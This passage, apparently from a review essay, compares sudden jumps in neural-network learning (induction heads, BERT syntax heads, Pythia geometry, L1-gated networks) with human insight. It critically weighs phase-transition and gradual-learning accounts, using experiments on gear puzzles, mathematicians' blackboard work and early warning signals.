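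Chen and colleagues trained the model three times with different random seeds. Each time, the specialised heads appeared within a short period, and the loss fell steeply over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. After the heads had formed, the model's ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones rose sharply. This order suggests the internal structure made the ability possible. These abrupt changes also appeared under continuous metrics.

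They located each break at the step where the curve's slope increased most. Every curve that bends has such a point, so the method can show which of two changes came first but cannot show that either was abrupt. The evidence for abruptness is the shape of the curves.

To test whether the heads matter, the researchers added a term to the loss that penalised attention between grammatically linked words, which kept the specialised heads from forming. After 100,000 steps, the normal model chose the grammatical sentence 74% of the time and the altered one 67%, where guessing would give 50%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. The result does not establish this, because the altered model still did much better than chance, and the penalty may have hurt it just by cutting it off from useful words. Rewarding the structure instead did not improve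 grammar and made the model worse at predicting hidden words.

The timing of the penalty also mattered. When the penalty suppressed attention to grammatical links, the model developed an alternative strategy after about 6,000 steps. If the researchers lifted the penalty after 3,000 steps, the specialised heads formed earlier than usual and the model predicted words slightly better, though this advantage faded with longer training. If they lifted it long after the alternative had developed, the sudden rise in grammatical attention never came. Although it took an artificial penalty to produce, this result is closer to a person's fixation on an unsuitable approach than anything in the induction-head experiments, because one way of doing the task blocked another.

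### An early change in Pythia

In the cases so far, researchers knew which structure to look for. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, instead measured the overall geometry of a model's representations, the lists of numbers that stand for each token as it passes through the layers. For each document and layer they calculated

u = (distance between this document's average and the average of the others)² / (spread within the document)

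and the effective number of directions in which the document's tokens vary. If the variation is equal along k directions and absent in all others, that number is k. Eight trained models from five families ended up in the same small region of a graph of these two quantities. Most of the 156 networks with random weights drifted away from it from layer to layer.

Song and colleagues then examined 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Two measures changed together between training steps 256 and 512. In the deeper layers, the share of document states inside the region rose from almost zero to a large majority. The "inertia coefficient", which measures how far the shift in one layer carries over into the next, dropped to nearly zero. A third measure, the rate at which neighbouring paths through the layers converge, rose smoothly from about zero. Song and colleagues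 interpret the change as a phase transition, with training steps as the control parameter.

The first measure counts how many states have crossed a boundary, so it has the same weakness as right-or-wrong scoring. If many states moved steadily in the same direction, they could cross at nearly the same time. The inertia coefficient does not depend on such a cutoff, so it is better evidence of an abrupt change. But Song and colleagues can reproduce its drop by averaging the values for the two phases, weighted by the share of states in each, so the two measures may reflect a single change. They studied only one model in training, and each checkpoint came after about twice as many steps as the last, so the change could have taken up to 256 steps, as many as all the training before it. They compare the change to the formation of induction heads, but geometry alone cannot show what the model had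 learned to do.

### The case for calling it restructuring

Psychologists distinguish restructuring a representation from getting better at using the same one. By that standard, induction heads are the best example in machine learning. Before they form, the representation at each token's position contains no usable record of the previous token. Afterwards it does, and the network can predict the next token from what followed the current token last time. Because this method does not depend on particular tokens, it works on random sequences, but it also produces new errors such as the one with "Mrs Potter".

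Some evidence also suggests that the new method replaces an old one. In Singh and colleagues' network, first-layer heads at first helped produce the answer directly, perhaps through simple associations between tokens. By the end of training, blocking that direct contribution lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. The first layer was still essential, but now because it supplied the second layer with records.

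A sceptic can reply that the network mostly adds something new rather than reorganising what it has. It does not have to give up a false belief about the task. On the plateau it follows the rule of choosing a label that appears in the input, and that rule remains correct after the jump. This objection is strong if restructuring requires rejecting a mistaken view, as it does in the four-tree puzzle. The small networks qualify if restructuring requires only a new representation that makes a better method possible. The case for restructuring is weaker for BERT, whose alternative strategy is less well understood, and weaker still for Pythia, where researchers have found a change in geometry but have not identified the methods used before and after it.

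## The view that human insight is a phase transition

Song and colleagues interpreted an early change in a language model as a phase transition, and some psychologists interpret human insight in the same way. In the psychologists' view, a person stuck on a problem is in a stable state, called an attractor. A stray idea briefly disturbs this state before the person returns to the old way of thinking. The attractor weakens over time, until a disturbance that would once have worn off tips the person into a new understanding, much as cool iron flips its magnetisation once the opposing field is strong enough.

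If human insight is a phase transition, it and some jumps in neural networks could be examples of the same kind of change, whether or not a network feels anything. The view can also be tested, because it implies that people's behaviour should become less stable before they reach a solution, even though they often say the solution came from nowhere.

The Dutch psychologists Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar anticipated this view in the early 1990s, when they applied catastrophe theory to child development. Catastrophe theory is a branch of mathematics that shows how smooth changes in a few controlling quantities can make a system jump. Young children, for example, think that pouring water into a taller glass makes more of it, while older children know that the amount stays the same. If children jump from one stable state, or attractor, to another, their test scores should form two clusters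 with few scores in between. Children close to the jump should give more variable answers and take longer to settle after a disturbance. These models concerned months or years of development, but later researchers looked for similar signs within an hour of problem solving.

### Why a weakening state should become more variable

A ball at the bottom of a steep bowl rolls back quickly after a nudge, and in a shallow bowl it rolls back slowly. If x is the ball's distance from its resting point, a small disturbance shrinks as

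x(t) = x(0) × e^(−λt)

where λ is the strength of the pull back to the resting point. As an attractor weakens, λ falls towards zero and recovery takes longer and longer. This is critical slowing down.

Real systems get nudged all the time. When each nudge wears off slowly, new ones add to what is left of the old ones, and the system strays further. For steady random nudges of strength σ,

variance = σ² / 2λ

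so if the pull drops to a quarter of its former strength, the variance quadruples and the typical distance from the resting point doubles. Successive measurements also become more alike, because the system recovers less between them. The correlation between measurements one unit of time apart is e^(−λ), which is 0.37 when λ is 1 and 0.90 when λ is 0.1. Statisticians call this correlation autocorrelation. As Lade and Gross (2012), in *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, explain, critical slowing down causes both variance and autocorrelation to rise, and the two are among the most widely used early warning signals.

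Rising variance can be a misleading signal. The formula gives a higher variance if λ falls, but also if σ grows while the attractor stays equally strong. In a person working on a puzzle, a larger σ could mean only that they have started trying more things.

### Students who discovered a rule about gears

*The nonlinearity of pupil diameter fluctuations in an insight task* (Vásquez-Pinto, Morales-Bader and colleagues, 2023) traces the dynamical account of insight to the psychologist James Dixon and his colleagues. In 2009, Dixon's group tested it on 33 students, who looked at still pictures of interlocking gears and predicted which way the last gear would turn if the first turned clockwise. At first the students traced the motion from gear to gear, or labelled the gears alternately clockwise and counterclockwise. But 22 of them discovered that they only had to count the gears, because the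 last one turns clockwise if the number is odd and counterclockwise if it is even.

A camera recorded where the students were looking 60 times a second. From the changes in the direction of their gaze, the researchers picked out stretches in which the eyes roughly repeated an earlier pattern of movement, and noted how long each stretch was. They then calculated

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of these stretches that have length i. If all the stretches are equally long, the entropy is 0. If three lengths are equally common, it is 1.58. The theory predicts that entropy should rise as the old way of working breaks down and fall as a new one takes over.

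Over the six trials before a student first used the odd-even rule, average entropy rose and then fell, more steeply than it did before other trials. A measure of how strongly slow changes in gaze outweighed fast ones also rose and fell in the students who found the rule, but not in the 11 who didn't. Accuracy, response time, and the number and length of pauses in eye movement did not predict the discovery.

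The evidence is fairly weak. There were only 22 discoveries, and the pattern in entropy improved the prediction just enough to pass the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance. The timing of this pattern is also ambiguous. Entropy had already fallen before the trial on which a student first used the rule, so the student may have reorganised the task some trials earlier without yet acting on it. If so, the measure detected a change that had already happened and did not predict it.

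Dixon's group also added randomness to gear tasks in experiments. According to Vásquez-Pinto and colleagues, more people then found a better strategy, and found it sooner. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers caused the disturbance, and larger disturbances should help a system leave an attractor. However, the randomness may also have made the gears harder to trace, which would give people an ordinary reason to look for another method.

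A more basic objection is that the students were never stuck. They got 84% of the problems right before they discovered the rule, and their old strategies kept working. Vásquez-Pinto and colleagues report that critics call the gear task a "pseudo-insight" task for this reason. Finding the rule still counts as insight if insight only requires finding a better strategy, but the experiment cannot show what happens when a person is at an impasse.

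### Mathematicians at the blackboard

Tabatabaeian, O’bi and colleagues (2025), in *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians’ sudden insights*, studied people who were really stuck. They filmed six mathematicians, each working alone at a blackboard on two problems from the Putnam competition. The median score in this American contest for undergraduates is usually zero or one out of 120. The 12 sessions lasted about four hours in total. One researcher, who did not know the hypothesis, noted every time a mathematician's attention moved from one inscription to another, such as from an equation to a diagram. Another noted every spoken sign of insight, such as "aha" or "oh, I see", and found 24.

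Attention that moves between equations and diagrams has no obvious variance, so the researchers measured how unpredictable each move was. The surprisal of a move is

h = −log₂ P

where P is the probability of that move given the mathematician's moves over the previous 60 seconds. A move that always happens has a surprisal of 0, one that happens half the time has 1, and one that happens a quarter of the time has 2.

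One mathematician had drawn a line to represent an interval of numbers. She usually turned from it to a nearby list of numbers, a move with an average surprisal of 1.2, or a probability of about 44%. About 30 seconds before one of her insights, she turned instead to a triangle on the other side of the board, a move with a surprisal of 3.16, or a probability of 11%.

Across all sessions, surprisal averaged 1.23 shortly before an insight, 1.25 shortly after one and 1.07 at other times. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 43%, 42% and 48%, so the effect is too small for an observer to detect in a single move.

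Surprisal might also differ by accident, for example because a mathematician had more inscriptions to choose from at some times than at others. To check this, the researchers shuffled the order of the inscriptions within each session 500 times. Shuffling keeps the number of visits to each inscription and the times at which attention moved, but breaks the link between them. The real increases before insights (p = 0.03) and after them (p < 0.01) were larger than expected from the shuffled data, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of this kind. The test does not rule out similar rises without an insight, such as when a mathematician abandons one approach for another that also fails.

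Surprisal began to climb more than two minutes before the spoken insight, peaked after it and then fell steeply. Tabatabaeian and colleagues interpret the fall as the mathematician settling into a new way of working. This fits the theory, but so far it is based on only 24 insights from six people, so one or two people with unusual habits could shift the averages considerably.

### A minimal model of being stuck

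To show how hidden instability could produce unpredictable behaviour, Tabatabaeian and colleagues built a small mathematical model. It describes a mathematician's understanding by one number, U, which runs from 0 for complete misconception to 1 for perfect understanding:

dU/dt = γ(1 − U)² / (0.1² + (1 − U)²) − U(1 − U)

The first part is the drive to innovate, which pushes U up and is strongest when understanding is poor. The control parameter γ sets the strength of this drive. The second part is fixation on the original idea, which pulls U back down. Fixation is strongest at U = 0.5 and weak at both ends of U's range. The model also adds small random changes to U.

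Understanding comes to rest where the two parts are equal. Setting them equal and dividing by 1 − U gives

γ = U(0.1² + (1 − U)²) / (1 − U)

As U increases from 0, the right-hand side rises from 0 to a peak of about 0.2604 near U = 0.52, falls to about 0.18 near U = 0.89, and then rises without limit. The resting points for a given γ are the values of U where this curve has height γ.

When γ is below 0.18, the only resting point is a confused state of low understanding. Between 0.18 and 0.26 there are three resting points: a stable low state, a stable high state, and a threshold between them. If understanding is nudged past the threshold, it keeps rising to the high state. Otherwise it falls back. As γ grows, the low state and the threshold move towards each other until they meet at the peak of the curve and vanish. Past γ ≈ 0.26, the drive to innovate therefore exceeds fixation everywhere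 below the high state, and understanding rises until it reaches about 0.96.

The equation also gives the speed of recovery from small disturbances:

| γ | Understanding in the confused state | Threshold | Recovery time | Typical spread, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | None | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 26 | 4.5 |

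Recovery time here is 1/λ, in the model's own units, and the spread is calculated from the variance formula. Most of the slowing down happens very close to the tipping point, where the threshold is so near that a small nudge will probably tip the system before the spread reaches the value in the last row.

The researchers ran the model 24 times, raising γ steadily from 0.1 to 0.3. In each run, U determined how likely a simulated mathematician was to move from one to another of 25 inscriptions. As γ approached 0.26, U became more variable and the moves became less predictable. Average surprisal was 0.86 just before and just after the insight, compared with 0.75 at other times. The real mathematicians showed a similar pattern.

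The match is weaker support than it seems, because surprisal can rise in the model without any critical slowing down. The simulated mathematician follows one set of probabilities when completely confused, another when fully enlightened, and a mixture of the two in between. If a confused mathematician always moved from the equation to the graph, and an enlightened one always moved from the equation to the table, both would be perfectly predictable. A mathematician halfway between them would choose either with equal probability, and surprisal would rise from 0 to 1. Since the confused state itself moves from 0.11 to about 0.5 before it vanishes, some of the rise in surprisal should come from this mixing alone.

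That drift is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a person makes no progress until the insight comes. In the model, understanding rises nearly halfway to its maximum while the person is still "confused". If U stood for knowledge of the answer, people solving anagrams should have had plenty of partial knowledge, but Smith and Kounios found little or none. Eye-movement results are mixed. Attention to the crucial elements rose late in *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving* but earlier in other experiments. However, U has no agreed unit and no one has measured it, so these results don't refute the model.

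Tabatabaeian and colleagues say that the model is not meant as a realistic account of the mental process. They adapted the equation from ecology. If X = 1 − U stands for confusion, it becomes

dX/dt = X(1 − X) − γX² / (0.1² + X²)

which is a standard equation for plants that grow back while animals graze on them. Confusion plays the part of the plants and innovation the part of the animals. An overgrazed pasture can collapse suddenly under this equation, but a pasture has no view of a problem to restructure. So even if human insight and a jump in a neural network both turned out to be phase transitions, that alone would not show that the network had restructured anything. The model also leaves out why γ should grow. The researchers raise it themselves, whereas a theory of insight would have to explain what weakens a person's hold on a bad idea.

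### Other reasons for unpredictable behaviour

A mathematician who is getting nowhere may decide to try something new. Books on problem solving recommend this, and Tabatabaeian and colleagues list it among the possible causes of the rise in surprisal. The mathematician would then leave the old attractor by pushing harder, even though the attractor was as strong as before.

Frustration might loosen a person's attachment to the first idea, as the phase-transition view requires, or it might just make them restless. The blackboard itself might also contribute to the insight. An old equation stays in view after the mathematician has stopped thinking about it, so a chance glance can reveal a connection. In that case, unpredictable moves would cause the insight rather than just being symptoms of an unstable mind.

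The interpretation is open, since the same researchers had earlier explained these 24 insights as new combinations of existing ideas, without mentioning a loss of stability (Tabatabaeian, Deluna and colleagues, 2022, *Mathematical insights as novel connections*). In that analysis, they calculated each probability from the whole session so far instead of from the last minute. Surprisal was 2.14 in the minute before an insight, 2.19 in the minute after and 1.98 at other times. Just before an insight, only 3.5% of the mathematicians' interactions with the board introduced a new inscription, compared with 7.4% when no insight was near. This suggests that they were linking material already on the board, which fits the view that jumps come from combined skills.

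The two explanations are compatible, since a person might start making new connections because an old idea no longer constrains their thinking. But surprisal measures only the new connections, so researchers would need other evidence to show that the constraint is gone.

Cristopher Moore, a physicist and mathematician at the Santa Fe Institute who was not involved in the work, told *Scientific American* that he would like to see the statistics combined with detailed interviews about what the mathematicians were thinking ("Scientists See 'Eureka' Moments in Mathematicians' Chalkboard Writings"). The interviews might show which mathematicians decided to explore and which drifted into it, although people often can't explain where an insight came from.

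### When did the insight happen?

Surprisal peaked after the mathematicians said "aha", but it may still be a warning sign of insight, because the late peak has at least two possible explanations. The transition may continue after a person first notices it, as the mathematician tries the new idea in different parts of the problem. The measure also lags because it compares each move with the previous minute, so anyone who starts working in a new way will look unpredictable until the new habits fill that minute.

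Late signals occur even in systems that have a tipping point. Lade and Gross simulated a lake in which heavier fishing makes the population of predatory fish collapse. When they calculated variance from only one measurement a year, it rose during or after the collapse. A late peak is therefore compatible with a phase transition, though a late signal is less useful for prediction.

The moment of speech is also an uncertain marker of when the insight occurred. A mathematician may have the crucial idea, check it silently for a minute and only then exclaim. The unpredictable moves before the "aha" would then be a result of the insight. The gear experiment has a similar problem, because it dates each discovery by the first trial on which the student used the rule. Neither experiment measured the change in understanding independently of speech or strategy, so neither can establish that the instability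 came first.

### A test on a puzzle that gets people stuck

Vásquez-Pinto and colleagues tested whether the gear-task findings would hold for a puzzle with a real impasse. They gave 67 children, aged 6 to 12, a board with eight coins and asked them to move two so that every coin touched three others. The solution requires placing coins on top of others, so people who consider only flat arrangements fail, as they do with the four-tree puzzle.

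The researchers recorded the width of the children's pupils, which changes with mental effort and surprise as well as with light. They compared the last two minutes of recordings from the 24 children who solved the puzzle with those from the 43 who did not. If the gear results applied here too, entropy should have been higher in the solvers at some point before the solution.

The paper says in several places that the solvers had higher entropy or more uncertainty, but its statistics show that their average entropy was lower. The measure that compares slow and fast fluctuations, which had distinguished the students who found the gear rule, did not differ between the two groups of children. The paper describes its findings as partial support for Dixon's account, but the experiment is closer to a failed replication of the rise in entropy.

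Part of the problem may be the entropy measure, which describes how varied the lengths of repeated stretches are rather than disorder in the everyday sense. When Vásquez-Pinto and colleagues tested it on three artificial signals, the most random one had the lowest entropy. A fall in this kind of entropy can therefore accompany greater randomness, which may be why they read low entropy as uncertainty. But if either a rise or a fall can indicate instability, the theory needs to predict which one will occur.

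The ordinary standard deviation of pupil width separated the groups better. It was clearly higher in the solvers, as critical slowing down predicts, but it did not rise as they approached the solution. The difference could also come from fatigue, because the solvers took about six minutes on average, while the other children had been trying for about 20 minutes when they stopped. The experiment is therefore poor evidence either for or against a phase transition.

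### Transitions without signals and signals without transitions

Early warning signals are appealing because they are supposed to work in any system, even one that nobody understands well. Dablander, Pichler and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipating Critical Transitions in Psychological Systems Using Early Warning Signals*, tested this by simulating a system with two stable states. They varied how often they measured it, how much noise it received and how fast it approached the tipping point. Noise easily disrupted the signals, and whether they appeared depended strongly on the details of the system.

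Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues (2024), in *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology*, explain why a system can change state without a warning. Their examples concern mental health, but the same distinctions apply to puzzles:

| What causes the change | An example in problem solving | Should critical slowing down come first? |
|---|---|---|
| The old attractor slowly weakens | Repeated failure loosens a wrong assumption | Yes |
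| The controlling quantity changes at once | Someone gives a decisive hint | No |
| A strong push overcomes an intact attractor | The solver happens to see an object that suggests the answer | No |
| The attractor moves without weakening | The solver improves a partial solution step by step | No |

Several of these could count as insight, so a missing signal refutes only the claim that the old attractor weakened slowly beforehand, not the broader claim that insight is a jump between attractors. This protects the theory from failed replications but also makes it harder to test.

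Early warning signals can also be false alarms. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show warning signals but never undergo a critical transition. Helmich and colleagues add that critical slowing down can precede some gradual changes. Rising variability before an insight would then be compatible with a gradual change in understanding.

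Psychologists have tested the signals most thoroughly on depression and other disorders, where a sudden relapse or recovery would be the transition, with discouraging results. *Detecting impending symptom transitions using early-warning signals* followed 41 people starting therapy and found rising autocorrelation in 89% of those whose symptoms then improved abruptly, but also in 62.5% of the others. Only nine people improved abruptly, so there were about eight correct alarms and 20 false ones. Rising variance occurred in about 11% of the people who improved abruptly and 12% of those who did not, so it did not help predict who would. *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal* studied 37 people who had recovered from depression and were coming off medication, and found signals before about a third of relapses. The signals have also done poorly in ecology, where an analysis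 of 126 ecosystems cited by Helmich and colleagues found them before only 13% of transitions.

Defenders of the signals can reply that researchers may have measured the wrong variables, since a few variables may govern a transition while others show no sign of it. *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder* offers this as one explanation for missed episodes, citing van der Maas and Molenaar. Mood ratings taken a few times a day may also be too sparse to catch a slow recovery, whereas an eye tracker takes dozens of measurements a second. Failures in depression research are therefore weak evidence about whether signals precede insight. They do show that finding an average rise before known transitions is not enough, and that researchers must also count the rises that no transition followed. The blackboard study compared average surprisal near insights with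 the average at other times, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

A more direct test would be to disturb people and time their recovery. *Early Warning Signals in Phase Space* points out that such experiments can reveal critical slowing down without relying on variance or autocorrelation as proxies. For example, an experimenter could briefly draw a solver's attention to an unfamiliar part of the problem and measure how long their attention takes to return to the parts they usually focus on. If the old attractor is weakening, recovery from equally strong disturbances should take longer as the insight approaches. If the solver has just decided to explore, their attention may wander more without recovering more slowly from each disturbance.

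## The view that gradual learning is enough to produce insight-like jumps

The phase-transition view explains a sudden insight by the weakening of a stable state. Other researchers think ordinary learning in small steps can produce the same sudden behaviour, without a special process for insight. They base this on the mathematics of networks with more than one layer and on an experiment in which people and very small networks did the same task.

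### How small steps produce a steep curve

The two-weight example for the combined-skills view had a plateau followed by an S-shaped climb. An exact formula gives the length of such a plateau. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, credit the general solution to Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, who in 2014 studied deep linear networks. These networks have several layers, but each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A linear network with several layers can't compute anything that one layer couldn't, so any plateau must come from how it learns.

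If the weights start small and the inputs are uncorrelated, learning splits into independent modes. Each mode links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs. Let *a* and *b* be a mode's weights in two successive layers, S the value their product should reach, and v the average square of the input. The two-weight example is the case in which S and v are both 1. In general, if the weights start out equal, their product u changes at the rate

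du/dt = 2v × u × (S − u)

The factor u keeps growth slow at the start, and the factor S − u slows it again near the end. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = S / (1 + (S/u₀ − 1) × e^(−2Svt))

Here u₀ is the starting value. The product is halfway to its target when the second term in the denominator equals 1, which gives

waiting time = log(S/u₀ − 1) / (2Sv)

with a natural logarithm. If S and v are both 1, a product that starts at 0.01 gets halfway after 2.3 units of time, and one that starts at 0.0001 after 4.6. A starting value a hundred times smaller therefore only doubles the wait.

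The network is learning throughout the plateau. The product doubles about every 0.35 units of time from the beginning, but a change from 0.0001 to 0.0002 has no visible effect on the output.

A network with a single weight θ in place of the product ab has no plateau, because it learns at the rate v(S − θ), which is fastest at the start. A two-layer network can also lack a plateau if its weights start at very different sizes. The difference a² − b² stays constant during training, so if one weight starts large and the other tiny, the large one hardly changes and the tiny one learns almost as if it were the only weight. A long plateau therefore requires both weights to start small.

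### From saddle to saddle

When *a* and *b* are both zero, the slope of the loss is also zero, although the loss is far from its minimum. Moving both weights in the same direction lowers the loss and moving them in opposite directions raises it, which makes this point a saddle. A network that starts near a saddle leaves it slowly because the slope there is small.

A network with several modes can pass near a series of saddles. Suppose three modes all start at 0.0001 and have a target of 1, but v is 4 for the first, 1 for the second and 0.25 for the third. They get halfway to the target after 1.2, 4.6 and 18.4 units of time. Once the network has learned the first mode, it is near another saddle, where the other two have barely begun to grow. The loss levels off, drops when the second mode grows, and levels off again. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle learning. A similar argument with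 three factors accounted for the plateau before induction heads form.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, tested whether the formula can predict jumps in a nonlinear network. The network had to learn five tasks. In each task, it received 32 zeros and ones and had to determine whether the number of ones in three particular places was odd or even. The second task came up about a third as often as the first, and the fifth about a thirteenth as often. Frequency corresponds to v in the formula, so the network should take proportionately longer to learn a rarer task.

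The researchers fitted one constant in the formula to a network that learned a single task. The formula then predicted when a two-layer network trained on all five tasks would learn the later ones. They got an equivalent result with a transformer.

This is a real but limited prediction. The formula treats the solution to each task as already available, whereas the network has to discover which three places matter. The fitted constant, which slows the formula down 22-fold, represents that search. The tasks are also unrelated, unlike language skills, which overlap. In their 2025 paper, Nam and colleagues propose the same mechanism for emergent abilities in large language models, which extends it well beyond these conditions.

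### A task with a hidden shortcut

Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, compared people with networks that learn in this way. They showed 99 people clouds of 200 moving dots. In each cloud, between 5% and 45% of the dots moved together along a diagonal, and the rest moved randomly. People had two seconds to press one of two keys, and a happy or sad face then showed whether they were right. The correct key depended on which diagonal the dots followed, and people had to learn this rule from the feedback.

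The dots in each cloud were either all orange or all purple. The colour was random for the first 400 trials. For the next 400, without announcement, it matched the correct key every time. Motion still gave the right answer too, so nobody had to change strategy.

On the hardest trials, in which only 5% of the dots moved together, people got about 60% right and were not improving before the colour became informative. Someone who suddenly did much better on these trials was almost certainly using colour. Löwe and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy on them and calculated its slope at the steepest point:

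steepness = m × (highest accuracy − starting accuracy) / 4

where m sets how sharply the curve bends. They adjusted this number for how well the curve fitted the data. For comparison, they ran a control group of 20 people for whom the colour stayed random throughout. Anyone whose steepness exceeded the highest value in that group counted as having switched abruptly.

By this standard, 49 people switched, and 39 of them said afterwards that they had used colour. Another 18 people reported using colour but did not meet the standard, perhaps because they had started to use it gradually. The behavioural measure and the reports agreed for 71 of the 99 people. The researchers needed a behavioural measure because a network cannot report whether it used colour.

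They applied the same procedure to 99 networks:

| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt switches | 49 of 99 | 46 of 99 |
| Accuracy on the hardest trials just before the switch | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on the hardest trials just after the switch | 83% | 86% |
| Average delay after colour became informative | 130 trials | 175 trials |
| Spread of the delays | ±95 trials | ±105 trials |

The networks therefore reproduced three features that Löwe and colleagues regard as the behavioural marks of insight. The change was sudden, occurred in only some learners, and came after a delay that varied widely. The people and networks that did not switch abruptly ended up much less accurate on the hardest trials.

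Some of the agreement comes from the design, because the researchers adjusted each network's motion input until its early accuracy matched one person's, and they chose the learning rate to match people's average learning speed. The two counts of switches are also not quite comparable. The control group for the networks had 99 members, while the one for people had 20. The highest of 99 values is usually higher than the highest of 20, so the standard was stricter for the networks.

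A network paired with a person who switched was no more likely to switch than any other network. Whether a network switched therefore did not depend on how hard its motion input was or on the order of its trials, so the likely cause was randomness in its training.

The results describe only people who had already learned the motion rule well, because another 96 volunteers failed to reach 85% accuracy on the easier trials and never saw the second phase. Löwe and colleagues reply that earlier studies without this requirement found similar switches. They also ran two experiments to check whether the hard trials had prompted people to look for another strategy. One replaced feedback with instructions and made the motion on the hardest trials completely random, and the other introduced the hard trials only later. A substantial number of people switched in both experiments.

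### A network with two gates

The main network has only four adjustable numbers. It receives motion and colour as one number each, x_m and x_c, whose signs indicate one key or the other. It then calculates

output = g_m × w_m × x_m + g_c × w_c × x_c + noise

and chooses a key by the sign of the result. The *w*s are weights, and the *g*s are called gates because an input has no effect when its gate is zero. All four start at 0.01. Mathematically, a gate is just a second weight, so each input passes through a product like the one in a deep linear network.

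What sets the gates apart is a penalty in the loss:

loss = ½ × (output − y)² + λ × (|g_m| + |g_c|)

Here y is +1 or −1, depending on the correct key, and λ is 0.07. The penalty is a form of regularisation, which programmers often use to stop a network from relying on unhelpful inputs. This version, L1 regularisation, pulls a gate towards zero equally hard however small the gate already is.

While colour is random, the penalty closes the colour gate. The penalty does not act on the colour weight, and with the gate closed that weight has almost no effect on the output, so training hardly corrects it. The training program also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every weight and gate on every trial. If nothing opposed this noise, it would typically move a weight about 1.4 from its starting value over the 800 trials before colour becomes informative. By then, the colour weight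 therefore ranges from small to large across networks.

This difference affects whether the gate can open. Let e be the average error that motion leaves for colour to correct. It is 1 if motion contributes nothing and 0 if motion already produces the target output. The average size of the colour input is 0.22. According to the rule by which the gates change, a nearly closed colour gate tends to open only if

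0.22 × (size of the colour weight) × e > 0.07

This requires an error above about 0.27 if the colour weight is 1.2. If the weight is 0.4, the error must exceed 0.8, which is possible only if motion contributes little. A network below this threshold stays there until random changes make its weight large enough, which may happen soon, late or never. Once the gate starts to open, the weight grows faster, which opens the gate faster still, and accuracy on the hardest trials rises steeply.

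The inequality also fits what happened when Löwe and colleagues varied λ. A larger λ raises the threshold, and they found that fewer networks switched and the ones that did switched later. The network's learning rule stayed the same before, during and after the switch.

### Silent knowledge

Löwe and colleagues use the term "silent knowledge" for what the colour weight holds while its gate is closed. On the first trial with informative colour, this weight averaged 1.2 in the networks that would later switch and 0.4 in the others. The colour gates were close to zero in all the networks, so no difference in their use of colour was visible. Within five trials, the push on the colour gate had grown noticeably in the future switchers, but their behaviour did not change until an average of 175 trials after colour became informative. By the end, their colour gates averaged 0.7, compared with 0.07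 in the other networks. Their motion gates had fallen to 0.2, compared with 0.5 in the others, so they had largely replaced motion with colour.

To test whether the hidden weights matter, the researchers set the weights in 99 new networks to the average sizes found in the networks that had switched, just as colour became informative. They left the gates alone, so the change could not immediately affect the networks' answers. The share that switched abruptly rose from 46.5% to 70.7%. This is good evidence that the hidden weights help cause the switch, though nearly 30% of the networks still did not switch.

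"Knowledge" is a misleading word for much of this. The difference between 1.2 and 0.4 already existed on the first informative trial, when colour had not yet predicted anything, so the larger weights could not have contained the information that colour matters. They did not need the right sign either, because a negative weight with a negative gate gives the same product as two positive ones. These networks had a head start by luck. They began to learn about colour only afterwards, in the period before the gate had opened far enough to affect their choices, and "silent learning" fairly describes that period.

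No network switched without random changes. Adding them only to the colour weight and gate soon produced many switches, but adding them only to the motion weight and gate had very little effect. All networks switched when the standard deviation of the changes exceeded about 0.05. This is hard to reconcile with the main simulation, where fewer than half switched at 0.05, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

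The researchers also compared the total random change accumulated by networks that switched and networks that did not. They found no difference and concluded that momentary fluctuations matter most. But they compared averages, in which upward and downward drifts cancel out. The supplement to an earlier version of the paper, *Regularised neural networks mimic human insight* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2023), also gives the spread. When colour became informative, the accumulated change in the colour weight had a spread of ±0.8 in the networks that later switched and ±0.5 in the others. We would expect this difference if a large drift in either direction helped networks switch.

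### Other penalties

The researchers repeated the simulation with L2 regularisation, whose pull is proportional to the size of the gate. At a gate of 0.01, the L2 pull is a hundred times weaker than the L1 pull, so a nearly closed gate opens much more easily. They also trained networks without any penalty. The table combines these results with those of the main experiment:

| Learner | Share that switched to colour | Average delay | Final accuracy on the hardest trials |
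|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49.5% | 130 trials | 82% |
| Networks with L1 penalty | 46.5% | 175 trials | 79% |
| Networks with L2 penalty | 96% | 100 trials | 97% |
| Networks without penalty | 99%, less abruptly | 70 trials | 100% |

Only the L1 networks resembled people in all respects, and they did so by learning less well. Nearly all the other networks found the shortcut, and did so sooner. Löwe and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that strongly suppressing unused inputs may help in more complicated tasks, but they have not tested this.

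The value of λ, 0.07, was also chosen arbitrarily. Since the share of networks that switch depends on λ and on the amount of random change, the theory did not predict the close match between 46 and 49. The stronger result is that a single small network can produce sudden, selective and delayed switches together.

Results from a larger network weaken the claim that L1 regularisation is special. This network had an extra layer of 48 units between input and output, with a gate on every connection from the inputs. Only 18 of 99 such networks (18.2%) switched abruptly under an L1 penalty. With an L2 penalty, according to the 2023 version, 51 of 99 did, which is much closer to the human figure. Löwe and colleagues still report that only L1 networks show all three features, and they take the wide range of delays in the larger L1 networks as a sign that the main result is not limited to their simplest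 design. The results do show that larger networks can switch abruptly, but which penalty best imitates people seems to depend on the network's design.

### Whether insight needs a mechanism of its own

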